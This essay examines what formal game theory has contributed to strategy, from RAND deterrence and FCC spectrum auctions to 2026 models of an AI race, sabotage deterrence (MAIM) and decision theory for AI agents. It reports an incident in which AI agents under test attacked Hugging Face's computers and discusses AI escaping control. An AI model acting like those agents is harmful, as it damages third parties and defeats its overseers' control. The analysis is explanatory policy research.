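There is no sign that the theory influenced the talks. Aumann explained in detail how the talks inspired the theory and where it spread afterwards, but he mentioned no delegate who used it and no proposal that it changed. He did claim practical influence elsewhere, saying that game-theoretic thinking had influenced Kennedy's handling of the Cuban missile crisis, and that game theorists had pointed out that the Soviet Union might see American fallout shelters as preparation for an attack, since shelters reduce the harm from retaliation. The claim about Cuba is doubtful. Vahrenkamp (2019), in *Nominal Science without Data*, reports that Paul Erickson and five other scholars rejected the idea that game theory had been important in resolving that crisis.

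The team wrote its reports between 1966 and 1968, and for many years other researchers could get them only as bootleg copies. The agency had paid for the work, so its own negotiators could presumably have read it, but they would have found it hard to apply. They would have needed a list of the possible Soviet arsenals with a probability for each. The main result also covers zero-sum games with very many rounds, while arms talks make sense only if both sides can gain, and a delegation may get only a few chances to make a serious offer. Diplomats already know that an offer reveals information. The theory adds a way to calculate how much to reveal, but the calculation requires payoffs that nobody in Geneva could have written down.

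The project did far more for mathematics. The reports finally appeared in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Aumann, 1995), and the publisher's summary says that the research "soon became much more generalized". Aumann's foreword to *Repeated Games* (2015), by Jean-François Mertens, Sylvain Sorin and Shmuel Zamir, traces the theory's growth at a research centre in Belgium from the late 1960s. The 1995 book won a prize for operations research, and the citation, quoted in INFORMS's *Michael B. Maschler*, credits the theory with a profound influence on economic thinking.

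Another idea may have come out of the team's meetings, though Aumann was not sure how it began. In Schelling's puzzle of heads and tails, the equilibrium that treats the players alike gives each an average of only $1.20. If both see a coin land and agree to follow it, each wins $3 half the time and $2 the other half, and neither gains by ignoring the coin. In 1974 Aumann published a general version, *correlated equilibrium*, in which players act on signals that may be correlated.

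### An application that worked

Game theory's clearest practical success came in 1994, when the US government began auctioning the right to use radio frequencies. The Federal Communications Commission had earlier given licences away, first after hearings and later by lottery. After Congress authorised auctions in 1993, the commission had to write the rules, and telephone companies hired economists to advise on them. The most influential proposals came from Paul Milgrom and Robert Wilson, two of the four theorists who had explained cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and from Preston McAfee.

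Selling licences one at a time by sealed bid would have created two problems. First, licences are worth more together. Suppose a company values Los Angeles and San Diego at 10 each alone but 30 as a pair. If it bids 15 for each and wins only one, it loses 5, so it will bid cautiously for both. Second, nobody knows what a licence will earn. If three companies value a licence at 80, 100 and 120, each bids its estimate, and the licence is worth 100, the winner loses 20. Sensible bidders allow for this *winner's curse* by bidding less.

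The commission adopted an auction in which all the licences were on sale at once. Companies bid in rounds, saw the results, and could keep bidding on any licence until a round passed with no new bids. A company could watch the prices of the Los Angeles and San Diego licences together and switch to other cities if they rose too far. It could also learn from its rivals' bids what they thought the licences were worth. Companies would otherwise have had a reason to wait and watch the others bid, so Milgrom and Wilson added an activity rule, under which a company that stopped bidding lost the right to bid on as much later.

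The first sale, in July 1994, raised $617 million for ten national paging licences. The next large one ended in March 1995 and raised about $7 billion for 99 mobile telephone licences. Later American spectrum auctions have brought the total to more than $200 billion. Game theory deserves credit for only part of this, because the licences were valuable and any reasonable auction would have raised a great deal. Its contribution is how much better these rules did than the next best ones would have, which nobody can measure exactly.

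Several things made the problem easier than deterrence. The government wrote the rules and could enforce them, whereas no one could impose rules on the Soviet Union. The bids were in money, so nobody had to decide how to weigh cities against lives. The designers didn't need to know the payoffs, because they wanted rules that would work for a wide range of values, and each company supplied its own values when it bid. Finally, they could test the rules. Charles Plott, an economist at the California Institute of Technology, ran laboratory auctions with paid subjects before the real ones, and the commission could correct its mistakes in the next sale.

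The commission did make mistakes. In 1996 it sold licences to small companies on credit, and several of the largest winners couldn't pay. Bidders also found ways to bargain that the commission had not foreseen. In one auction, US West was competing with another company, McLeod, for licence 378 in Rochester, Minnesota. US West began to bid on licences that McLeod was winning elsewhere, in amounts ending in 378, and McLeod gave up Rochester. Schelling would have recognised this as tacit bargaining. The commission later stopped bidders from choosing the last digits.

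The auctions were a benefit of game theory as a whole, and RAND contributed to them indirectly. They drew on Nash's equilibrium, Harsanyi's treatment of private information, and a theory of bidding that other economists had developed since 1961.

### What the historians conclude

In *The World the Game Theorists Made*, the historian of science Erickson describes how game theory survived disappointed hopes. In his account, which Weintraub (2016) reviews in *Game Theory and Cold War Rationality*, von Neumann and Morgenstern's book was in 1944 "less a secure achievement than a promissory note". It appealed to people because they could put its varied notation, metaphors and results to their own uses.

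Different groups kept different parts of game theory. At RAND the theory of zero-sum games became a special case of optimisation, and by the 1960s systems analysis dominated. Economists kept the theory of how to measure the value people place on outcomes. Psychologists took up the prisoner's dilemma, and in the 1960s their work became part of the debate about arms control.

Biologists made the most surprising use of the theory. In 1973 John Maynard Smith and George Price used games to study fights between animals. They looked for a way of behaving that no rare alternative can displace once most of a population has adopted it. Animals don't have to calculate, because those that behave less successfully leave fewer offspring. Maynard Smith had not known of Nash's work. Peter Hammerstein, a student of Selten's, later told him that this stable way of behaving was a Nash equilibrium.

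Weintraub, a historian of economics, thinks economists will find Erickson's ending unsatisfying because it gives no verdict. He defends the ending by comparing it to a history of the Office of Naval Research, which would describe how the office operated without concluding that it "worked" or "didn't work". That is reasonable for historians, but someone deciding whether to fund such research still needs a verdict. Weintraub writes in his summary that game theory helped frame and solve planning problems in the 1950s, but he doesn't name any.

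Vahrenkamp, a logistics consultant in Berlin, argues that game theorists reduced social situations to small tables, invented the numbers at their desks, and never returned to the situations they had started from. The result, he says, was "only nominal mathematics without application". He cites a 1950 volume on games that the Office of Naval Research paid for as part of a logistics project, though the editors wrote in the foreword that they intended no applications. He also cites a RAND paper about shareholders voting, which Shapley presented in 1961. Shapley explained that the shareholders were there only to help the reader.

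The charge fits most games of nuclear strategy, whose numbers were invented, but Vahrenkamp takes it too far. He claims that mixed strategies are useless in politics because history happens only once. But Blue's die protects the bomb carrier as well on one mission as on a hundred, because it keeps Red from knowing where the bomb is. He also writes that the mixed strategies in Nash's equilibrium could not be computed, but the one in Schelling's puzzle can be computed with a few lines of algebra.

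His strongest point is that nobody has published an application of game theory to a social problem that uses a payoff table drawn from data. The spectrum auctions are consistent with this, since their designers had no such table, but they show that a useful application may not need one.

Despite their different tones, Vahrenkamp and Erickson both describe a theory that spread through universities without solving the problems its sponsors had in mind. In the library catalogue of the Technical University of Berlin, Vahrenkamp counted 40 books on game theory from before 1964 and 225 from 1988 to 2000. He takes the increase as a sign of fashion, and he is partly right, but fashion doesn't explain why biologists and auction designers found the theory useful.

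### What RAND would have lost

Without game theory, RAND's advice to the Air Force would have been much the same. The basing study hardly used it, and Schelling had several of his main ideas before he joined the staff. The clearest loss would have been his model of surprise attack.

Without the investment, RAND would probably have lost some good mathematicians too. Bellman and Quade both began by working on duels and became more useful to RAND in other work. Linear programming, a method for dividing limited resources among tasks, became one of RAND's main tools, and solving a zero-sum game is the same mathematical problem. The second edition of Williams's primer, in 1966, added a chapter on using linear programming to find mixed strategies.

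The Air Force's investment was mostly wasted as a way to obtain strategy. It was good value as support for science, since it went largely to theorists' salaries, but the Air Force received few of the benefits. Game theory would have existed without RAND. Von Neumann and Morgenstern published their book before RAND existed, and the Navy paid for Albert Tucker's seminar at Princeton, where Nash, Shapley and Shubik were all young members. RAND gave these people jobs, summers together and a place to circulate papers, and by 1952 its bibliography of game theory had more than 200 entries. Without that support, the field would have grown more slowly. Even the prisoner's dilemma, RAND's best-known contribution, would probably have been discovered elsewhere, as Raiffa's similar experiment suggests.

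## What have formal models contributed to AI strategy so far?

AI strategy is the set of choices that governments and companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind make about the pace, safety and control of advanced AI. The companies compete to build the most capable systems while warning that people might lose control of them. Each company's best choice depends on what it expects its rivals to do, and the same is true of the United States and China. Researchers have been writing formal models of this contest since 2013. In 2026 the companies began to argue in public about how to slow it down, so it is now possible to check whether anyone used the models.

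### Racing to the precipice

The usual starting point is *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. It models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI, each of which can go faster by skimping on safety.

There are n teams. Each has a random capability c between 0 and µ and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e is the teams' enmity. A team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

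Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, when people knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Now let one team lower its safety by a small amount ε:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s, and losing to an equally careful rival is worth s(1 − e), so the team gains se × ε/µ.
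- With probability 1/n the team would have won anyway, and its AI is now more likely to fail by ε, so it loses ε/n.

Teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the loss. This is the Nash equilibrium:

s = µ/(en), or s = 1 if µ/(en) is above 1.

For example, suppose µ is 2 and e is 1. A team gains one point by dropping all its precautions, while luck in capability can be worth up to two. With two teams, s is 1 and nobody takes risks. With five teams, s is 2/5, so the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. Each of the five expects a payoff of 0.08, which is a one-in-five chance of winning multiplied by a 0.4 chance of avoiding disaster. If all five were completely careful, each would expect 0.2, but then each would have a reason to cut corners.

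Knowing more makes the teams less careful. If each team knows its own capability x but not the others', its equilibrium safety is x/(en − e + 1), so weak teams take the largest risks. If everyone knows everyone's capability, only the leader's margin over the second team, Δ, matters. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team has to cut its own safety to just under s − Δ. It gets about s − Δ by overtaking and s(1 − e) by letting the leader win, so it will overtake if s is above Δ/e. The leader therefore has to keep its safety down to Δ/e to win. If e is 1 and the leader is 0.3 ahead, the risk of disaster is 70 per cent.

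These are the chances of disaster that the formulas give when e is 1:

| | Two teams, µ = 2 | Five teams, µ = 2 | Two teams, µ = 10 | Five teams, µ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nobody knows any team's capability** | 0 | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| **Each team knows only its own** | 33% | 67% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| **Everyone knows every team's** | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Extra teams usually increase the danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill counts for much more than risk-taking. In that case only weak teams skimp on safety, and the winner among five teams is less likely to be weak than the winner among two. The effect of information surprised Armstrong and colleagues more. In the last column, the risk rises from zero to 22 per cent only because the teams can see how close the others are.

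The report concluded that teams should merge where they can and build trust across companies and nations, because lower enmity always reduces the risk. Teams should sometimes also keep their capabilities secret, though the report noted that secrecy makes trust harder to build.

Nobody has measured µ or e. With five teams and µ at 2, halving the enmity from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk of disaster from 60 per cent to 20, so the model can support either alarm or calm. It is most useful for showing whether each factor raises or lowers the risk. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), an essay that cites the model, uses it this way when it warns that those "prepared to throw safety out the window" may reach superintelligence first, though that warning can be made without the formulas.

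### When would a country rather not race?

In the 2013 model, each team chooses only how careful to be. Some later models let the players decide whether to race at all. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), two countries each choose between racing and a moratorium. The safety level is 1 under a moratorium and 0.85 for a country that races. A country gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if it loses safely, so W measures how much worse it is to come second.

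A simplified version shows what depends on W. Let the countries be equally strong, let a country that races alone always win, and let any race carry a 15 per cent risk of a disaster worth 0 to both. These are country A's average payoffs:

| | W = 0.2 | W = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Neither country races** | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| **Only A races** | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| **Only B races** | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| **Both countries race** | 0.77 | 0.64 |

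If B races, A does better by racing too, in both columns. If B holds back, A does better by holding back when W is 0.2 and by racing when W is 0.5. The first column is therefore an assurance game and the second a prisoner's dilemma. The game changes when W passes 0.3, which is twice the risk of disaster. As in the nuclear tables, the advice depends on one number that nobody can observe. If the risk were above one half, a country would never gain by racing against a rival that held back, no matter how much it wanted to win.

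*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also models a race between two players, and states its limits. It treats the players as identical, though the real race may include private companies and smaller states. It also fixes the rate at which safety research advances, and leaves to later work the case where players choose how much to invest in safety. Its authors expect their main results to hold with more than two players.

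### A race in which the firms can watch each other

Fudenberg and Koh published the most developed model of 2026 on 24 September, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. They asked when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government making them. Fudenberg helped develop the modern theory of repeated games, and in this model the firms can change speed at any moment and respond to each other.

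Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of safety research, rises at a fixed speed g that is below 1. While the more capable firm is above the threshold, there is a constant risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's. Pacing means advancing at the same speed as the threshold.

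In the simplest version the danger is a fixed rate λ whenever the leader is above the threshold. Take numbers that the paper uses in one of its examples, with α = 2, β = 1, g = ½ and a discount rate of 3, which measures how much the firms prefer profit now to profit later. A firm that races instead of pacing gains half a unit of capability per unit of time, so each unit it gives up saves it two units of time in danger. The saving is 2λ, in the same logarithmic units as the growth in profit. The cost of giving up that unit depends on the rival:

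- If the rival doesn't slow down, the firm loses 2, the whole effect of its own capability on its profit. Slowing down is worthwhile only if λ is above 1.
- If the rival gives up a unit too, the firm loses only 1, because it no longer suffers from the rival's progress. Slowing down is worthwhile if λ is above ½.

In general the two limits are (1 − g)α and (1 − g)(α − β). Below the lower limit, two firms that start level at the threshold won't pace forever, and both would rather race. Above the higher limit, all-out racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader gains by holding back for a while even against a rival that never does. Between the limits, either racing or pacing can be an equilibrium, so the firms are again in an assurance game, this time played over time. With λ at 0.9, for example, a firm's discounted profits are 0.40 if both pace and about 0.34 if both race, yet a firm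 that expects its rival to race should race as well.

The firms can sustain pacing with a threat like the one Nash described in his comments on Alchian and Williams. Both pace until one deviates, and then both race forever. Faster safety research, more patient firms and greater danger all make pacing easier to sustain. But faster safety research doesn't remove the equilibrium in which both firms race. In a version where the danger grows with the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

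Information has the opposite effect from the one it had in the 2013 model. Fudenberg and Koh added a lag between a firm's developing a capability and deploying the result, which its rival sees only at deployment. A firm can then race in secret and build up a lead. With the numbers above and λ at 0.9, pacing can be sustained with a lag of up to about 0.61 units of time. At that limit, a firm that cheats will be earning 84 per cent more than it would have by pacing, and its rival 26 per cent less, before the rival's response reaches the market. A longer lag turns the assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, in which each firm would cheat although both would prefer pacing to racing.

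The two results conflict because the teams in the 2013 model move only once, so a team that learns a rival is close behind can respond only by taking more risk. Firms that compete repeatedly can use the same information to detect cheating. Repeated competition is closer to how companies behave, since they release new AI models every few months and watch one another's releases.

The model leaves out things that matter in practice. Its two firms count only their own profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that firms which also cared about the harm to society would pace more readily. The speed of safety research is fixed, although companies decide how much of it to do. In the version with a lag, a system creates no danger until the firm deploys it. That assumption failed in the best-known accident of 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that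 hosts AI models, in July. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on an internal research model, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight to the legal problems of slowing down.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports a finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that splitting an industry into more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. This agrees with most of the 2013 results on the number of teams. The paper's own model separates three reasons to race: impatience, the share of the danger that falls on others, and the prize for beating a rival. The paper describes the underlying mechanisms as familiar and claims that its contribution is to separate them and estimate their size. Other researchers have had AI systems play a simplified race, as in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026).

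### Deterrence by sabotage

The best-known deterrence proposal in AI strategy, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), did not come from any of these models. AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, introduced it in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They named it after mutual assured destruction, the standoff in which each nuclear power could destroy the other even after being attacked first.

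Hendrycks and colleagues argue that no great power will let a rival build a far superior AI. If the rival lost control of it, everyone's survival would be at risk, and if the rival kept control, its enemies' survival would still be at risk. States will therefore disable threatening AI projects before they succeed, and expecting this should deter anyone from starting one. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this dynamic to the nuclear standoff. Their reasoning resembles a dominance argument, since the rival's project is intolerable whichever way it turns out, but it is informal bargaining theory and not a solved game.

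The proposal can be written as a small game with invented numbers. Country A decides whether to start an all-out project to build superintelligence. If A doesn't start one, both countries get 0. If A does and B leaves the project alone, A gains 100 and B loses 100. If B sabotages it, A loses data centres worth 10, and B loses 30 because A may hit back.

Once A has started, B would rather lose 30 than 100, so it will carry out its threat to sabotage the project. The equilibrium in which A holds back because of that threat therefore passes Selten's test. The threat of nuclear retaliation may not, because the victim of an attack may have nothing to gain by retaliating.

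The difficulty is in deterring A. Ellsberg's critical risk is the chance of punishment above which a threat works. Here it is (100 − 0) ÷ (100 + 10), or about 91 per cent, compared with 10 per cent in his original case. Losing some data centres is a small punishment for attempting something that might bring world dominance, so A will hold back only if it is almost sure that sabotage would succeed. If A expects sabotage to lead to a war with a payoff of −90 for A, the critical risk falls to 53 per cent. If A instead thinks that its AI may well escape its control, and so values the project at only 20, the critical risk falls to 67 per cent. Either belief makes A easier to deter, but the threat still has to be much more certain than a nuclear one.

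The comparison with nuclear weapons also fails because protecting missiles made the nuclear standoff more stable, while protecting an AI project has the opposite effect. If A buries its data centres or spreads them out, B's threat weakens, and B has a reason to attack before the work is finished. B also has to see how far A has got, and the lag in Fudenberg and Koh's model shows how valuable a secret lead can be. They mention the sabotage proposal and a similar one that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in 2026, but the punishment in their own game is a return to racing. They think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. If so, the threat of a return to racing could sometimes be a sufficient deterrent without anyone attacking a data centre.

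### How the companies argued about slowing down

The debate of 2026 is a good test of whether such models matter, because the participants were discussing the situation the models describe. It began in February, when Semafor reported that Anthropic had revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need as they become more capable. The company dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This resembles the 2013 result in which the leading team's safety is Δ/e, so that a team with no lead takes no precautions. But a company can reach that conclusion without a model, by looking at its rivals.

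In June 2026 Anthropic became the first leading laboratory to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to an Axios report of 31 July relayed by the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网). In July employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. It had 1,171 signatures at first and 1,386 by September. The statement says that each company and country is under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow". One signatory, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the letter helped to create common knowledge of the possible need for coordination. In game theory, common knowledge is something that everyone knows, that everyone knows the others know, and so on.

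On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive published his own plan. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for changing his mind about slowing down, which he thought had made little sense in 2023. AI was increasingly speeding up the building of its own successors, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. He proposed three steps:

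- Each company gives independent evaluators permanent access to its work, much like that of its employees. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

The other laboratories answered quickly. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and said his company would also admit evaluators. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the essay the "right path forward" and linked it to his own proposal for a standards body, which could eventually coordinate a slowdown, according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk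 later said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, holding back releases while research continues is the wrong way to slow down, because it lengthens the lag in which a rival can cheat.

American antitrust law could also treat an agreement among rivals to hold back their products as an illegal deal to restrict output, and Holland & Knight warns that existing exemptions give only partial protection. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, writes that Amodei asked for a waiver so that the companies could discuss joint limits. According to AP's *The problem with slowing down AI*, Altman thought the companies didn't need to wait for one before acting on safety.

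Critics doubted the motives behind the plan, and *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, argued that it would protect established companies from new competitors. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by the blogger Alberto, recounts that President Trump rejected the call, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that Xi Jinping's side dismissed it as a "Cold War playbook". Even so, at the end of September Trump and several companies signed a voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which backed outside checks on the companies.

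In November, Amodei (2026) went further and outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He listed five principles, including embedded evaluators and a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still considered a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He also explained the "Race to the Top", the informal theory on which he had founded Anthropic. The company asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices won them over. He says those companies take more interest in the practice after a few such conversations.

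In game terms, this is a claim that competition for staff rewards safety, which could offset part of the gain from cutting corners. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that the company is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and so draws others into both races. Amodei acknowledges the tension, since the company's example works best when it is in front, and staying in front speeds up the field. A model could include both effects, but comparing their sizes would require data.

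### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game?

Ifeng's report calls the companies' position a classic prisoner's dilemma, because everyone might be safer if all slowed down together, but any company that slows down alone may lose. That description also fits an assurance game, since holding back alone is a mistake in both games. The companies are in an assurance game only if each would slow down once it was sure its rivals had.

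This matters for policy because a trusted inspector may be enough in an assurance game, where companies need reliable evidence about one another. In a prisoner's dilemma, they need a penalty large enough to change the payoffs.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, is one of the few works to examine the label. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. The paper presents the view of those who want to win the race as a payoff matrix in which racing is dominant for both countries. It then argues that this view overstates the benefits of winning and understates the dangers, and that racing makes the opponent more likely to race. If that is right, the matrix has the wrong payoffs and racing isn't in a country's interest. The paper also sensibly warns that only the order of the numbers in its matrices is meaningful,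 but even the order can depend on a guess about the danger, as the example with W shows.

Public statements are poor evidence about which game the companies are in. A company gains when its rivals slow down, whether or not it plans to do the same, so it has a reason to praise restraint in either game. Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence. Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) applies this test to Amodei's plan. Admitting evaluators who may publish bad news means spending money and giving up secrecy, so it is a credible signal. The plan's other two steps are demands that would also bind competitors.

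Anthropic did take the first step alone, and OpenAI promised to match it. OpenAI also paused some of its training after the attack on Hugging Face. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, a company would do these things only if it gained something else from them, such as a better reputation or less trouble with regulators. These steps also sacrificed little compared with giving up a lead in capability. They fit an assurance game slightly better, but they don't rule out a prisoner's dilemma.

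Amodei seems to expect some companies to refuse to cooperate, since The American Conservative quotes him as preferring regulation because it covers "even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". One company that would race no matter what the others did could be enough to make the rest race too, as in Schelling's model of the burglar, where one man shoots because the other is likely to be irrational.

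The case of the two governments looks worse. If Trump meant his remark literally, W is close to 1, and holding back makes sense only if the risk of disaster is about one half or more. But politicians say such things for many reasons. His government also agreed with China to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, a step that Amodei applauded.

The same distinction helps with an objection to the evaluators. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that bank supervisors, whom Amodei cites as a precedent, have an effect only because the government can punish the banks. Companies that let in evaluators face no such penalty. Fudenberg and Koh's model offers a partial answer. An evaluator who reveals a firm's internal progress shortens the lag, and the rival punishes the firm by racing, though this endangers everyone. The threat works when the danger is in the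 middle range. When the danger is low, the firms won't pace at all, however good the inspectors are, and Karpf is right that somebody has to force them.

### Did a model change any decision?

The participants gave informal reasons in 2026. Amodei's two reasons were the speed of AI research and one alarming accident. The argument in the July letter is based on competitive pressure, and the closest it comes to game theory is Schulman's remark on common knowledge. No company or government has publicly said that a race model led to a decision about the pace of AI.

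The proposals also came before the models that examine them. Fudenberg and Koh's paper came out twelve days after Amodei's essay and opens by discussing it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* applies its model to the White House Accord, which had already been signed when the paper appeared in November.

Formal models may have had a looser influence. The 2013 report has shaped how people describe the problem, and its picture of teams cutting corners to finish first is now common in arguments about AI. Amodei warns of a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives". But that phrase is much older than the report, and people can think of it without working out a Nash equilibrium.

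The result about the lag could most easily affect a decision. It implies that an evaluator can not only keep a company honest with the public but also assure a rival that nobody is racing in secret, though only if the findings reach the rival quickly. A company that let in evaluators but forbade them to report on its unreleased models would lose most of this benefit. Like Schelling's advice to improve the enemy's warning system, this conclusion doesn't require anyone to know the exact size of the danger, as long as it is high enough that both firms would rather pace than race.

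## Does formal theory suit AI agents better than it suited statesmen?

The players in models of an AI race are companies and governments, and nobody knows their payoffs any better than RAND knew Moscow's. AI systems themselves might fit the theory more closely, because they are software that increasingly acts on its own and deals with other AI systems. Engineers can copy a program exactly, so it may face an opponent that reasons just as it does. They can also read a program before it acts and write its aims into it, which would supply the payoffs that strategists had to invent. If all this held for the AI systems that companies build, game theory might describe them well even though it described statesmen badly.

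### Playing against a copy

Suppose a program, A, plays one round against B, an exact copy of itself. These are the points that Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, used to test AI systems, with A's first:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 8, 8 | 0, 10 |
| **A defects** | 10, 0 | 5, 5 |

Defecting is the dominant strategy for both copies, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. But if both receive the same input and neither chooses at random, they must make the same move, so they get 8 points each by cooperating or 5 each by defecting.

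Under *causal decision theory*, an agent should choose the action with the best effects. A's move has no effect on B's, so A should treat B's move as fixed but unknown. If A thinks B will cooperate with probability q, A expects 8q points from cooperating and 10q + 5(1 − q) = 5 + 5q from defecting. Defecting is better by 5 − 3q points, which is at least 2 whatever q is. A therefore defects, B does the same, and each gets 5.

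Under evidential decision theory, an agent should choose the action that would be the best news. If A cooperates, it learns that B is cooperating too. That outcome is worth 8 to A, while defecting is worth 5, so A should cooperate.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed a third rule in *Functional Decision Theory*. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Under this rule, an agent treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks, "Which output of this very function would yield the best outcome?" A and B compute the same function, so that function's output determines both moves, and A should cooperate.

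Evidential and functional decision theory give different recommendations in other cases. Suppose a gene causes both a taste for smoking and lung cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Choosing to smoke would be evidence of having the gene, so evidential decision theory, on the usual reading, implies that a person shouldn't smoke. Functional decision theory permits smoking, because the decision doesn't affect whether the person has the gene.

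Yudkowsky and Soares claim that their rule also does better than both older theories in a problem about a hitchhiker. A driver finds a man dying in the desert and will take him to town if she can tell that he will pay her there. Once he is in town, paying gains him nothing, so a man who follows either older theory won't pay, and a driver who can see this leaves him in the desert. A man who follows functional decision theory will pay, so she rescues him. Schelling's house buyer faced the same difficulty and needed a bet with a third person to make his word believable. An agent that others can read, and that reasons as Yudkowsky and Soares recommend, could make believable promises without the bet, with the drawback that it could also make believable threats.

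Philosophers were arguing about such cases decades before today's AI agents. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) credits Steven Brams and David Lewis with noticing in the 1970s that a prisoner's dilemma against a similar opponent closely resembles *Newcomb's problem*. In that problem, you can take a closed box alone or also take an open box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box only if it expected you to take that box alone. Defenders of causal decision theory take both boxes, because their choice can't change what is already in the closed one. They make the same argument for defecting against a copy, since A can't alter the copy's move.

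A designer doesn't need to settle this dispute. If she knows that her program will meet copies of itself, her choice of program causes both moves, so even under causal decision theory she should write one that cooperates. The choice is harder when the opponent is only similar. Suppose B's move matches A's with probability r. By evidential reasoning A expects 8r from cooperating and 5r + 10(1 − r) = 10 − 5r from defecting, so it should cooperate only if r is above 10/13, or about 77 per cent. Functional decision theory requires working out how B's move would differ if A's own function gave another output, and nobody has a general method for that.

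*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* notes that the literature on Newcomb's problem has discussed opponents other than exact copies only informally, but AI agents are likely to meet such opponents. Two agents that run on the same language model usually have different instructions, and companies often run the models with some randomness. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models thousands of questions about nuclear policy, five times each, with the options in random order. On questions about escalating a crisis, all five answers agreed only 43 per cent of the time, and at least four agreed 67 per cent of the time. Two answers to the same question therefore matched between 57 and 71 per cent of the time. The questions had five options instead of two, so the comparison is rough, but a model that matched itself no more often than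 this would not meet the 77 per cent condition.

Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, had the three theories compete in a simulation and found that functional decision theory did well on classical problems in game theory. Results like this depend on what the simulated agents can know about one another. Functional decision theory gets higher payoffs than causal decision theory only where other agents' behaviour is tied to the agent's own reasoning, as it is between copies.

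### Programs that read each other

An agent that can read its opponent's source code doesn't have to guess how similar they are. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz formalized this case in 2004. Each player submits a program instead of choosing a move, and each program reads the other's source code and outputs a move in the original game. A *program equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium of this game of choosing programs, so neither player gains by submitting a different one.

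The standard example is a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, each gets 8. A player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 5, so neither player gains by switching. Cooperation is now an equilibrium in a single round, without the later punishment that Nash relied on in his comments on Alchian and Williams.

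Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, and so are unequal deals. For example, the shared text could have A defect one time in five while B always cooperates. A then averages 8.4 and B 6.4. B would rather have 8, but it gets only 5 if it submits a different text. Tennenholtz proved a general result of this kind. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes it as a *folk theorem*, after the similar result for repeated games. So players whose programs can read each other still have to settle on one of many equilibria, as Alchian and Williams did.

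Exact matching also breaks easily. Two programs that differ only by an extra space or a renamed variable will defect against each other. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of one program written in C++ and another in Python. Two companies would get no benefit from the idea unless they had agreed on the exact code.

### Proof and simulation

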